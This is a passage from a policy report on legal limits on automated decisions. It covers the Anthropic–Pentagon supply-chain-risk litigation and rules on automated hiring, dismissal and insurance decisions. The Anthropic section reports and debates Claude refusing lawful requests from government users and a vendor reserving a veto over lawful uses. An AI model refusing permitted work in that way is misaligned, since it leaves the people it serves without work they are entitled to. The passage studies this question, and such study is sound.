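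The record also contained little evidence of the "approval role". Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon at a December 2025 meeting that it would have to call them in real time for an exception to either ban. Lin found no evidence that the company had sought any other say over operations. Michael also pointed to an Anthropic executive who had questioned Claude's use in a military operation, but Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

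Lin's ruling did not preserve the two bans. She accepted that the Pentagon was free to choose another vendor but objected to what it had done beyond that.

### The appeals ruling and the request for rehearing

The other case went to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. On April 8, three judges refused to suspend the second designation while they considered it (order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy, *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation*, 2026). They weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military supplies during a war (quoted in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). In June the Pentagon reaffirmed the designation (Miller, *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court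 told*, 2026).

On September 25, 2026, the D.C. Circuit ruled against Anthropic by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The majority opinion focuses on how Anthropic trains Claude. The company builds restrictions and values into the model, which had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. There had also been a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an operation then under way. Judge Gregory Katsas concluded that the Pentagon had good reason to doubt that Claude would perform "as needed and intended".

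The courts disagreed partly because the two laws are worded differently. The law before Katsas covers the risk that "any person", rather than an adversary, may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product, which makes it easier to apply to a supplier acting on principle. The judges also disagreed about why the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic. Katsas held that it was for refusing an essential contract term, which is not protected speech, while Lin thought the public criticism had provoked the punishment. Lin had the better evidence on motive, since Michael's memo lists the company's conduct in the press among its reasons.

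Katsas's point about training deserves more weight than Anthropic's supporters tend to give it. Park's research on business advice suggested that a vendor's training can set a model's values in ways a customer cannot undo. An officer whose planning software refuses a lawful request during an operation has a serious problem. Lin answered that the known refusals, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, came from the ordinary commercial version of Claude and that Anthropic had worked to resolve them. The military version had fewer restrictions, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers tested each model before using it. The worry also applies to every company that trains its models to refuse anything, so it is a weak reason to single out Anthropic.

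On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argues that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. It also argues that he skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. The majority had found that the company received prompt notice and a fair opportunity to contest the decision afterwards, and the statute lets an agency delay notice in an emergency. The technology trade association CCIA objects in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the decision widens what counts as a supply chain risk and creates uncertainty for contractors.

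The court had not ruled on the request by November 20. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to grant it, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Those three cases can't show how often the court lets such rulings stand. For now, the California decision has removed one designation and the other remains in force.

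### Knowledge of the system and a private veto

Anthropic defends the ban on autonomous warfare by arguing that a developer has seen its model fail in ways that a buyer may not discover until the failure matters. Patriot crews would have benefited from a contractor that refused to let them use automatic mode among friendly aircraft. But the Pentagon can check claims about reliability with its own tests, and if a future model passed them, this argument for the ban would no longer hold.

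The surveillance ban is harder to defend on those grounds. Amodei complained that the law had fallen behind the technology. He may be right, but it is Congress's job to decide what the law should allow, and Anthropic's engineers have no special authority on that question. The company could reply that it was only choosing what to sell. Nobody has to supply a tool for a purpose they think is wrong, and Congress can take years to update the law.

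The government's best argument is about who answers for military decisions. Voters can remove a president who misuses the armed forces, but they have no say over a company's terms of service. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026), of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that generally supports the administration, says Lin gave too little weight to the "operational uncertainty" created when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful uses. If Michael described them accurately, the exceptions by telephone would have been a bad arrangement, because a commander with a missile approaching cannot wait for a company's executives to answer the phone. The Pentagon also has its own policy requiring human judgement over the use of force, so it could reasonably say that it didn't need Anthropic's ban to act responsibly.

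Whether a supplier's refusal amounts to a veto depends on the buyer's alternatives. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports the argument at the May hearing that a government unhappy with a model can choose not to buy it. That argument is good when several companies sell something similar, but it was weaker in 2025, when, according to DW, Anthropic was the only AI company the military had cleared for confidential work. A sole supplier's terms are close to a veto until the buyer has another option. The sensible remedy is to clear more suppliers, which the Pentagon could have done without punishing Anthropic.

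### When a refusal changes what happens

A buyer has a financial reason to leave a restrictive supplier if the forbidden use is worth enough. Suppose that use is worth w a year to the buyer, the best unrestricted rival is worse by d a year for everything else, and switching costs K. Over n years, switching pays if

n(w − d) > K.

If w is $10 million a year, d is $4 million a year and K is $30 million, switching pays for itself after five years. If the rival improves and d falls to $1 million a year, it takes three years and four months. If d is larger than w, the buyer never gains by switching, so the restriction holds.

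HireVue's change fits the last case, because facial analysis was worth so little to employers that few would have changed vendors to get it back. When Google and Microsoft withdrew, their customers still wanted the technology and rival vendors could supply it, so they continued with other suppliers.

Anthropic's bans stayed in place while it had no cleared rival, but it then lost the Pentagon as a customer because of them. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. Michael said the department had completed about two-thirds of its move away from Anthropic by June, MeriTalk reported in August. It isn't publicly known whether the military has used another company's model for either of the banned purposes. OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed on a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed in an internal memo as "safety theater". If the layer works, Anthropic's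 refusal may have helped to shape OpenAI's terms, but if Amodei was right, the dispute changed little except which company supplies the Pentagon.

The formula assumes that the buyer cares only about the uses it loses. Hegseth also objected to a company setting limits at all, which would have given him a reason to switch even if he never wanted to use Claude for either purpose. A government can also make refusal more expensive for the supplier. The agreement Anthropic stood to lose was worth at most $200 million, but the company told the California court that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Other suppliers considering whether to keep a similar ban now have to allow for a loss of that kind.

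## Legal limits on automated hiring and firing

An employer can avoid a software supplier's terms by switching suppliers, but statutes bind it whichever software it buys. Most laws on automated hiring and firing apply only if the software plays a large enough part in the decision. Each of these laws defines that threshold in a word or two, and employers and their lawyers pay close attention to the wording.

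| Law | When it applies | Employment decisions covered | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU data protection, Article 22 | Decision based "solely" on automated processing | Any with a significant effect on the person | May 2018 |
| EU AI Act | System intended for certain purposes | Hiring, promotion, dismissal, task allocation, monitoring | December 2, 2027 |
| EU Platform Work Directive | Software takes or supports the decision | Work through digital platforms | National laws due December 2, 2026 |
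| New York City Local Law 144 | Output used to "substantially assist or replace" human discretion | Hiring and promotion | Enforced since July 2023 |
| California privacy rules | Software replaces or "substantially" replaces human decision-making | Hiring, pay, promotion, dismissal and others | January 1, 2027 |
| California SB 947 | Employer relies "solely" or "primarily" on software | Discipline and dismissal | July 1, 2027 |

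### Decisions made "solely" by software

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to decisions based "solely" on automated processing if those decisions have legal effects or affect them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's preamble gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example. A company may still automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. If the company relies on contract or consent, it must let the person contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

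The recruiter read 50 of 1,000 applications, while a ranking and a default setting rejected the other 950. Those 950 applicants have a good claim under Article 22 because nobody looked at their applications. The 40 applicants she turned down after reading their applications do not have a good claim, even if the ranking influenced her view of them.

Suppose she had instead selected all 950 and clicked "reject". The employer would then say that a person had decided. But under guidance that European data-protection authorities adopted in 2018, a token gesture doesn't count as human involvement. The reviewer must consider the relevant data and have the authority and competence to change the decision.

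The same guidance is less strict about the contract exception. It accepts that an employer with tens of thousands of applications may need software to sift out the irrelevant ones. An employer with 1,000 applications would struggle to argue this, since one person could read them all in under two weeks. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed letting companies use the exception even where a person could have made the decision, which would remove that objection.

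### When a score counts as a decision

A company that only produces scores can argue, as Germany's main credit bureau SCHUFA did, that Article 22 doesn't apply to it because its customers make the decisions. After a lender refused a loan to a woman known in the case as OQ, she asked SCHUFA to explain her score. The company told her the score and how it calculated scores in general, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as trade secrets.

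On December 7, 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if someone else "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, perform or end a contract. The German court that referred the case said a poor score almost always led to a loan being refused. The judges were worried that, under a different ruling, the loan applicant would have no way to get an explanation. The lender could not explain a score it had not calculated, and SCHUFA, the credit agency that had calculated it, would not have been required to.

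Although the case was about credit, its reasoning fits recruitment well. A vendor that sends an employer a ranking, knowing that nobody reads below the fiftieth name, is in much the same position as SCHUFA. But the court did not say how much reliance on a score counts as drawing "strongly" on it. An employer that rejects 99 per cent of low-ranked applicants probably draws strongly on the ranking, while one that rejects 70 per cent when it would have rejected 60 per cent anyway probably does not. Many employers will fall somewhere in between, and the vendor may not know how much each one relies on its ranking.

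### Europe's rules for software at work

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, regulates these systems mainly by their intended purpose rather than by how much a reviewer relied on them. It classifies systems as "high-risk" if they are intended to filter applications, evaluate candidates, decide on promotion or dismissal, allocate tasks according to personal traits, or monitor performance. The Act exempts software that does not materially influence a decision, such as a program that only sorts documents, but the exemption never covers systems that profile people. A program that ranks applicants by predicted job performance almost certainly profiles them.

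Suppliers of high-risk systems must design them so that a person can understand their limits, resist automation bias and override the output. Employers must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must tell workers and their representatives before using one of these systems. These duties were due to start on August 2, 2026, but the EU postponed them to December 2, 2027. Since February 2025, the EU has banned software that infers workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons.

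The Act also has a rule that addresses scope creep almost directly. If an employer buys a general-purpose chatbot to draft job advertisements and a manager starts using it to rank applicants, the change of purpose makes the employer the legal "provider" of a high-risk system. The employer then takes on the supplier's duties, including testing and documentation, which add expense to a change that would otherwise cost almost nothing. The change is hard to detect, however, because the manager needs no new software or contract and the only trace may be in the chatbot's history.

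The Platform Work Directive goes further for people who find work through apps. Member states had until December 2, 2026 to write it into national law. It covers systems that support decisions as well as those that make them, and it requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account. The platform must give written reasons, and the worker can demand a review. Drivers such as those who took Uber to court in Amsterdam would no longer need to argue about whether software had acted alone.

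The directive also requires platforms to give reviewers the authority to override the software, and forbids platforms from dismissing or disciplining them for doing so. But it doesn't limit how many cases a platform can give each reviewer, and a platform could still discipline a reviewer who misses a speed target. It also doesn't cover warehouse workers, because their employers aren't digital labour platforms.

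### New York's "substantially assist or replace"

New York City's Local Law 144 covers software whose score, classification or recommendation an employer uses to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making" in hiring or promotion. The employer must commission an independent bias audit no more than a year before using the tool, publish a summary, and notify candidates who live in the city.

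The audit compares selection rates by sex, race and ethnicity, but not by age or disability. If a tool advances 40 of 200 men and 30 of 200 women, their rates are 20 and 15 per cent, and the women's "impact ratio" is 15/20, or 0.75. Federal guidelines treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of disparate impact, in which an apparently neutral practice disadvantages a protected group. Local Law 144 does not require the employer to stop using the tool, whatever the ratio.

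The city's rules define "substantially assist or replace" narrowly. The law applies only if the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached on other grounds. An employer can therefore fall outside the law even when the software largely determines the outcome.

Suppose an employer adds up two marks out of ten, giving the software's a weight of 40 per cent and the recruiter's 60 per cent. The software spreads candidates widely, with a standard deviation of 2.5. The recruiter gives half of them a seven and half an eight, a standard deviation of 0.5. After weighting, the software contributes 0.4 × 2.5 = 1.0 and the recruiter 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. If the two marks are unrelated, the software accounts for

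1.0² / (1.0² + 0.3²),

or 92 per cent of the variation in the totals. The recruiter's mark carries more formal weight, so the employer could plausibly say that it needs no audit, but the software largely determines who comes top.

For *Null Compliance*, published in early 2024, Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers as job-seekers might. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Employers for which they found no audit did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such tools, and others may have decided that a person's involvement took theirs outside the definition. Because employers make that judgement themselves and don't have to publish it, an outsider can't tell these cases apart. An employer whose audit shows a poor ratio also has an incentive to decide that its tool falls outside the definition.

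The New York State Comptroller examined the city's enforcement in December 2025. The responsible department relied mainly on complaints and had received two in two years. It had checked 32 companies' websites and found one problem, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies. When the auditors tested the city's helpline, operators misdirected three-quarters of their calls.

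Complaints are a poor way to find these violations, since an applicant who gets no notice is unlikely to know that software scored her. The size of the penalties is less of a problem. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, puts the maximum at $1,500 per violation per day, which could reach nearly $550,000 over a year, but even a fine that large does little to deter an employer that expects nobody to check.

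### California's "solely" and "primarily"

California's legislature first tried to regulate automated decisions across employment with SB 7, a 2025 bill covering hiring, promotion, discipline and dismissal. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that October. In his veto message, reported by HR Dive, he objected to "unfocused notification requirements" even for harmless tools and to limits that might stop employers from using software to reward good workers. He also pointed to forthcoming rules from the state's privacy agency.

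Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, then introduced a narrower version, SB 947, which leaves out hiring and promotion. Newsom signed it on September 30, 2026, his last day to act on bills. That day he also approved other measures that ABC News' *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) describes as responses to job losses and workplace surveillance.

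According to CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026), an employer may not rely solely on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss anyone. If the employer relies primarily on one, a person must corroborate the output, and the employer must disregard the output if that person cannot corroborate it or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. The worker must then receive a notice that the employer relied primarily on software, with the name of someone to contact and instructions for obtaining a description of the data about her.

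This is more specific than a general demand for oversight, because an inspector can ask the reviewer what she checked. But as CDF Labor Law describes it, the law allows the reviewer to look beyond the data that produced the output and does not require her to. If a faulty scanner makes a warehouse worker look slow, the scanner's records will confirm the low score. A manager would need a witness, a video or another week's figures to discover the mistake.

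Employers can also avoid the duty to corroborate by denying that they relied "primarily" on software. A manager who lists the software's score as one of four reasons for a dismissal can say the duty never arose, even if she would not have considered dismissing the worker without the score. The worker may have trouble proving otherwise, since the fullest notice goes only to workers whose employers admit to relying primarily on software.

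A violation can bring a civil penalty of $500. If proper corroboration takes $60 of a manager's time, an employer considering only that penalty would save money by skipping it whenever the chance of a fine was below 12 per cent. The state labor commissioner can also seek reinstatement, which would cost the employer much more. But *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (2026), from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, confirms that workers cannot sue under the law themselves. They need the commissioner, the attorney general or a local prosecutor to take up their case, and New York's experience with enforcement by officials isn't encouraging.

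### California's privacy rules and Colorado's rewritten law

The privacy rules Newsom mentioned partly fill the gap that SB 947 leaves in hiring. From January 1, 2027, larger businesses that use automated technology for significant decisions, including hiring, pay and dismissal, must notify people beforehand, explain on request how the technology worked, and in some cases let them opt out.

An early draft covered technology that "substantially facilitates" human decisions. The privacy agency removed that phrase in 2025 after businesses objected, so the final rules apply only if the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. They do not cover an employer whose reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision. This test is close to the one Zheng, Pan and Lan proposed for real approval.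 Because an employer with a competent reviewer avoids the other duties, employers have a reason to train their reviewers properly, but also a reason to claim competent reviewers they don't have.

Colorado has had more trouble settling on a threshold. Its 2024 law applied to AI that was a "substantial factor" in an important decision. It would have required employers to take "reasonable care" to prevent discrimination (HR Dive, 2026). The legislature delayed the law's start to the end of June 2026, then in May replaced it with a narrower one that takes effect on January 1, 2027. The new law applies when technology "materially influences" a decision, and it replaces the general duty of care with notices, explanations and a chance of human review.

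### Mobley's claim against Workday

Anti-discrimination law in the United States is much older than these statutes and applies no matter how automated a decision is. The main question in *Mobley v. Workday* is whether it covers the software's supplier as well as the employer.

Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. He alleges that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday's recruitment software and been rejected every time. One job required much the same qualifications as the contract post he already held at Hewlett Packard. He sent another application at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection less than an hour later. In February 2023 he sued Workday, but not the employers.

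Judge Rita Lin dismissed his first complaint but let him amend it, and in July 2024 she allowed the main claims to proceed (US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss*, 2024). She noted that the federal laws against discrimination by race, age and disability define an employer to include "any agent" of an employer. According to the complaint, Workday's customers had delegated to it a traditional part of an employer's job, rejecting applicants or advancing them to interview. If so, Workday could be liable as their agent.

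The alleged agent is Workday itself, so this doesn't conflict with DeMott's point that a program cannot legally be an agent. Lin looked at the function the employers had handed over, not how the work was done. She reasoned that a contractor who rejects applicants by software should have to obey discrimination law, just as one who rejected them by reading résumés would.

A supplier would not be an employer's agent if its software carried out the employer's instructions "in a rote way". Lin gave the example of an employer that uses a spreadsheet to sort people by date of birth and then removes everyone over 40. The employer chose that rule, not the spreadsheet company. Workday, by contrast, advertised "automatically dispositioning or moving candidates forward" on its website, and the rejections in the middle of the night suggested that no person had been involved.

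At the hearing, Lin asked about a hypothetical vendor that secretly programs its tool to screen out graduates of historically Black colleges. Workday's lawyer agreed that an employer who didn't know about the screening could not be liable for intentional discrimination. No one would then be liable for it unless the vendor was liable as an agent.

That argument is strong for intentional discrimination, but Lin dismissed Mobley's claims of that kind. The surviving claims allege disparate impact, for which an employer can be liable without knowing what the software does, so the gap is smaller than her example suggests. A practical gap remains, because Mobley would have had to sue 100 employers, each of which saw only its own applicants. Some states are making the employer's share of responsibility explicit. Mills reports that a Connecticut law in force since October 2026 stops employers from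 using AI as a defence to discrimination claims.

### From one applicant to 15,000

In May 2025 Lin let Mobley invite other applicants aged 40 or over to join his age claim. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) applied a low standard, close to asking whether the claim was plausible. The order's only immediate effect was to allow notices to go out, and Workday could challenge the group again once both sides had exchanged evidence.

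The order covers people who have applied through Workday since September 24, 2020, and whom its AI "scored, sorted, ranked, or screened" without recommending them. One of the tools, Candidate Skills Match, compares an application with the job description and labels the match strong, good, fair or low. Lin left the parties to work out whether a "good" match counts as a recommendation. Workday had argued that it makes no recommendations because its AI can't reject anyone without the employer's participation. Lin answered that software can take part in a decision without making the final rejection.

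The figure of 1.1 billion applications, often mentioned in accounts of the case, is Workday's own count of all the applications that employers rejected through its platform during the period. Workday gave the figure to argue that the group would be unmanageably large. Many of those employers had not switched on the AI features, and many of the applicants were under 40. More than 15,000 people have joined. In July 2025 Lin added to the case two features from HiredScore, a company Workday had bought the year before.

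Workday's next main argument was that the federal age law lets employees, but not job applicants, bring disparate-impact claims. Lin rejected this in March 2026. On June 22, she ruled on claims under California law. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that she held Workday can be directly liable for what it does on an employer's behalf, whether or not the employer is also liable. Because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its California headquarters, applicants in other states can use California's law.

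Lin also kept the disability claim of one plaintiff, a cancer survivor with asthma, who alleges that the software picks up signs of illness such as medical leave or gaps in employment. But Lin threw out another plaintiff's new race claim and a new theory that Workday was liable because it used the tools to hire its own staff, because she had not given permission to add either.

Workday denies discriminating. A spokesperson told HR Dive that the company's tools "don't make hiring decisions in California or anywhere else" and that customers keep full control.

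### Workday's motion to break up the group

On November 10, 2026, Workday asked Lin to dissolve the age group, which would leave each member to sue alone. It also opposed the plaintiffs' request for nationwide classes covering race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises both filings. Workday argues that for most of the 15,000 people "there is no evidence" that its AI ever scored them. It also argues that each employer's recruiters decide whom to reject, so a court would have to decide job by job whether Workday had acted as an agent.

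Workday also compares the employers named in the plaintiffs' own statements, and says that applicants met with the same rejection or silence from the 112 that had turned on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not. This comparison shows little either way. Suppose the features cut an older applicant's chance of an interview from 4 per cent to 3 per cent. Someone who applied to 25 employers of each kind would expect one interview from those without the features and 0.75 from those with them, a difference too small for her to notice. Over a million applications to each kind of employer, older applicants would lose 10,000 interviews to the features. A statistician would need about 5,300 applications to each kind to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect.

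The more serious problem is that the plaintiffs may not have the data for such a test. Workday says that the records they obtained contain no ages, that their expert therefore did not analyse age, and that the expert declined to give an opinion on what caused the rejections. In 2025 Lin had suggested using graduation dates instead of ages. If the plaintiffs can't show that the software treated older people worse on average, it won't matter whether Workday was an agent.

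Lin will hear the arguments on March 9, 2027. A week before their request for class status was due, the plaintiffs' lawyers asked for six more months, and Lin then questioned whether they could adequately represent so many people.

### Whether the case depends on federal guidance

The federal government has changed its position since Mobley sued. According to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025), the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces the federal employment discrimination laws, supported him in 2024 and cited guidance on AI and disparate impact that it later deleted. In April 2025 President Trump told agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority. The Supreme Court ruled in *Loper Bright* (2024) that courts should no longer defer to an agency's reading of a statute just because the statute is unclear.

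Chang (2026), in *Algorithm as Agent*, argues that the case against Workday survives all this because it never depended on the commission's views. Congress wrote "any agent" into Title VII, the main employment discrimination law, without defining it. In 1992 the Supreme Court held that an undefined term with a settled common-law meaning normally keeps that meaning. A court can therefore use the common-law definition, under which an agent agrees to act on someone else's behalf and subject to that person's control. Chang argues that *Loper Bright* strengthens this approach because it tells judges to find a statute's best meaning for themselves.

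Control is hard to establish because an employer can't inspect Workday's model or supervise it as it runs. Chang answers that the common law test is whether the principal has a right of control, however rarely the principal uses it. A lawyer is a client's agent even though the client can't tell the lawyer how to exercise professional judgement. An employer can switch off Workday's features, reconfigure them, override a result or end the contract.

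Chang argues that whether a software supplier counts as an agent depends on how much weight the software's output carries in practice. The supplier is an agent if recruiters almost never override the software's recommendations, but not if they treat them as one consideration among several. He denies that this would cripple the software industry, since staffing agencies have faced similar liability for decades and suppliers can share the cost with their customers by contract. California's regulations of October 2025 take a similar approach, defining an agent as anyone who exercises an employer's traditional functions on its behalf, including through an automated decision system.

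Chang is right about the guidance. Lin's 2024 order relied on the statutes and earlier cases. When Workday cited *Loper Bright* against the age claim in 2026, Lin replied that the precedent in question had not depended on deference to an agency.

His claim that the common law settles the matter is more doubtful. In *Miller v. Maxwell's International* (1993), the federal appeals court that covers California held that individual supervisors are not personally liable under Title VII. Supervisors are among the clearest examples of an employer's agents at common law, so they would be liable if "any agent" had its common-law meaning. Workday can therefore argue that Congress included the phrase to make employers answer for their agents, not to make the agents themselves liable.

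Lin distinguished *Miller* because Workday is not an individual with limited resources and its customers don't control it as tightly as they control their staff. These are sensible reasons for treating Workday differently, but they come from the law's purpose rather than the common-law meaning of "agent". Her second reason is also in tension with Chang's argument, which requires employers to control Workday enough to make it their agent. Several other federal appeals courts have accepted that outside companies can be liable as agents, so Workday may still lose on appeal, but the question is far from settled.

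Chang's test could also make it harder to bring the case on behalf of a group. If a supplier's status depends on how often recruiters override its recommendations, Workday could be an agent of one employer but not of another that uses the same product. Workday says more than 11,500 organisations use its software, and Chang's test supports its argument that agency varies from job to job. Lin avoided this problem in 2025 by focusing on whether the recommendations put older applicants at a disadvantage, regardless of how much weight each employer gave the recommendations. This suits a group claim better, but it makes a supplier responsible for scores that some recruiters may have ignored.

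### The polygraph ban

Congress took a simpler approach to the lie detector, an earlier machine used to judge job applicants. The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 bars most private employers from asking applicants or staff to take a lie-detector test, from using the results, and from punishing anyone who refuses. It covers any similar device used to give an opinion on a person's "honesty or dishonesty", so an employer can't avoid the law by saying the machine only advised a manager. People can sue for reinstatement and lost pay, and an employer can't make them sign away their rights as a condition of the job.

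Congress made exceptions for government employers and for some security and drug companies. Other employers may use a polygraph when investigating a theft or similar loss, but only on an employee who had access to the property and whom they reasonably suspect. Even then, they can't dismiss the employee over the result without additional supporting evidence. That evidence may be whatever made them suspicious, but it can't come from the polygraph. SB 947 is weaker on this point because a manager may corroborate a score with the data used to produce it.

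A ban suited the polygraph because polygraphs were so bad at screening. A National Research Council committee later considered a hypothetical test of 10,000 employees, ten of them spies. A test sensitive enough to catch eight of the spies would also fail almost 1,600 innocent people. Recruitment software varies much more in quality, and a ban as broad as the polygraph law would have prohibited the AI interviews that improved hiring in the Philippines.

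The ban covered only devices, so employers could still give applicants written honesty tests that asked about their attitudes to theft and whether they had ever stolen from an employer. In 1990 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment found too little research to show that these tests reliably predicted dishonesty at work, but employers could continue to use them.

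## Legal limits on automated insurance decisions

Most American rules on automated insurance decisions let insurers use the software on certain conditions. Some specify who must make a decision, some deal with discriminatory results, and others require insurers to set up internal controls. A few states ban insurers from using a particular input, as California does with credit history in car insurance.

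| Rule | What the insurer must do | Evidence of compliance | Growth it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage rule, California's SB 1120 | Have a clinician decide medical refusals, using the patient's own records | Approval and appeal rates, state inspections | Review that becomes nominal |
| Colorado's SB 21-169 | Look for and prevent unfair discrimination | Reports to the state regulator | Harsher decisions that affect all groups alike |
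| Commissioners' model bulletin | Write and follow a program for governing AI | The insurer's own documents | Any new use that its managers approve |

### Rules about who decides

Since January 2024, a federal rule has required private Medicare Advantage plans to apply traditional Medicare's coverage criteria. Plans may add their own criteria only where Medicare's are incomplete, and must publish them, so a plan can't lawfully use an algorithm to refuse care based on unpublished criteria. A physician or another professional with relevant expertise must review every refusal made on medical grounds.

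In February 2024 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, explained what this meant for software. A plan may use an algorithm to predict how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital, but it may not end the care because of the prediction alone. This guidance would rule out replacing doctors' judgement with nH Predict, as the plaintiffs allege UnitedHealth did. It might not rule out a target for keeping stays close to the forecast, since a medical director could still read each file before signing the refusal.

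Another federal rule requires these plans, from 2026, to publish how many prior authorization requests they approve, refuse and approve on appeal. The figures combine all services and don't show which refusals began with a software recommendation. CMS proposed further rules on AI for these plans in late 2024 but left them out of the final version in April 2025. *Medicare advantage becoming a disadvantage with use of artificial intelligence* (Raza, Gerke and Silcox, 2026) says that reports of AI-assisted blanket refusals have increased in recent years, particularly in Medicare Advantage. Some of that increase may come from closer attention by journalists and lawyers.

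California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, bars insurers from letting software deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another competent professional may do so. Any software the insurer uses must use the patient's own history and can't rely solely on group data. The insurer must also let state regulators inspect the software, and may not use patients' data beyond its stated purpose, which directly limits one form of scope creep.

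Nebraska forbids insurers to make AI the sole basis for a medical refusal, while Texas forbids them to use software to make one "wholly or partly". If a doctor spends 30 seconds before agreeing with a program's recommendation to refuse, a Nebraska insurer can say that the program was not the sole basis. A Texas insurer has a harder case, but can still say that the program only made a recommendation and the doctor made the whole decision.

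These laws would clearly forbid a program that refused claims with no doctor involved. They are weaker against reviews like those in the PxDx case, where doctors allegedly signed about one refusal a second. Signing without considering the patient's circumstances would break California's law, but a regulator would need the insurer's time records to discover it.

### Colorado's rules on discrimination

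Colorado's SB 21-169, passed in 2021, bars insurers from using outside consumer data, or models built on it, in ways that unfairly discriminate by race, sex, disability and several other traits. A reviewer reading one file can't see such patterns. The law covers marketing, pricing, underwriting and claims. Discrimination is "unfair" if the harm to a group exceeds what the data's connection with the insurer's losses and costs can reasonably justify. A score that disadvantages Black customers could therefore still be lawful if it predicts claims well enough.

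A Colorado regulation that took effect in November 2023 requires life insurers to document their data and models, describe how they test for discrimination, and report to the regulator. In October 2025 the state extended it to private car insurance and health insurance.

Colorado has been slower to specify the test. Its 2023 draft for life insurers would have required them to estimate applicants' race, which insurers rarely record, from names and addresses. If approval rates differed between racial groups by a statistically significant 5 percentage points or more, the insurer would have had to look for the cause. Two years later this was still a draft, so Colorado required insurers to have a testing process but had not told them what result would fail.

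Even a finished test of this kind would not detect some expansions of a system's powers. Suppose an insurer's software rejects 8 per cent of white applicants and 10 per cent of Black applicants. The insurer then lowers the cut-off and stops asking underwriters to read borderline files, and the rates rise to 28 and 30 per cent. The software now rejects at least three times as many people in each group, but the insurer still passes because the gap is still 2 percentage points.

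### The commissioners' bulletin

The National Association of Insurance Commissioners, which represents state regulators, adopted a model bulletin on AI in December 2023. About half the states have issued a version of it. The bulletin explains how regulators expect insurers to obey existing laws against unfair practices, and it creates no new offences.

Each insurer should have a written program for managing its AI systems from design until they are taken out of use. Senior managers answer to the board for the program, and the company checks its vendors. Controls should be stricter where a system could do customers more harm or where people are less involved in the final decision. Regulators can ask to see the program and its supporting records, so much of their evidence comes from the company they are examining.

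The bulletin tells insurers to watch for "model drift", the decline in a model's performance as the data it handles changes. An insurer could do this perfectly while using an accurate model for more and more decisions. It could catch that expansion through the same written program by recording what each system was first allowed to do and comparing this with its present use every year, but the bulletin leaves such details to the company.

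### Federal power over state insurance laws

In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws and asked for legislation to override them. An executive order can't repeal a state law, and California and Colorado both passed further laws on automated decisions in 2026. State insurance laws have some extra protection, because a 1945 federal law generally leaves insurance regulation to the states unless Congress legislates specifically about insurance.

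Older federal laws limit the states more. Most American workers with job-based health insurance are in plans that the employer funds itself, and federal benefits law exempts those plans from state insurance rules. Federal Medicare law also overrode most of the claims in the nH Predict case. State insurance laws do not govern traditional Medicare either, so Texas's ban on refusals by software does not apply to the company that now reviews Medicare requests there.

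### Medicare's WISeR pilot

That company is part of the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) pilot, in which CMS itself extended automated review. Traditional Medicare, which the government runs directly, had rarely used prior authorization. In 2023, prior authorization applied to less than 1 per cent of spending on Part B, which covers doctors' services and outpatient care, according to Ohio State University's *New Medicare coverage model broadens prior authorization requirements*.

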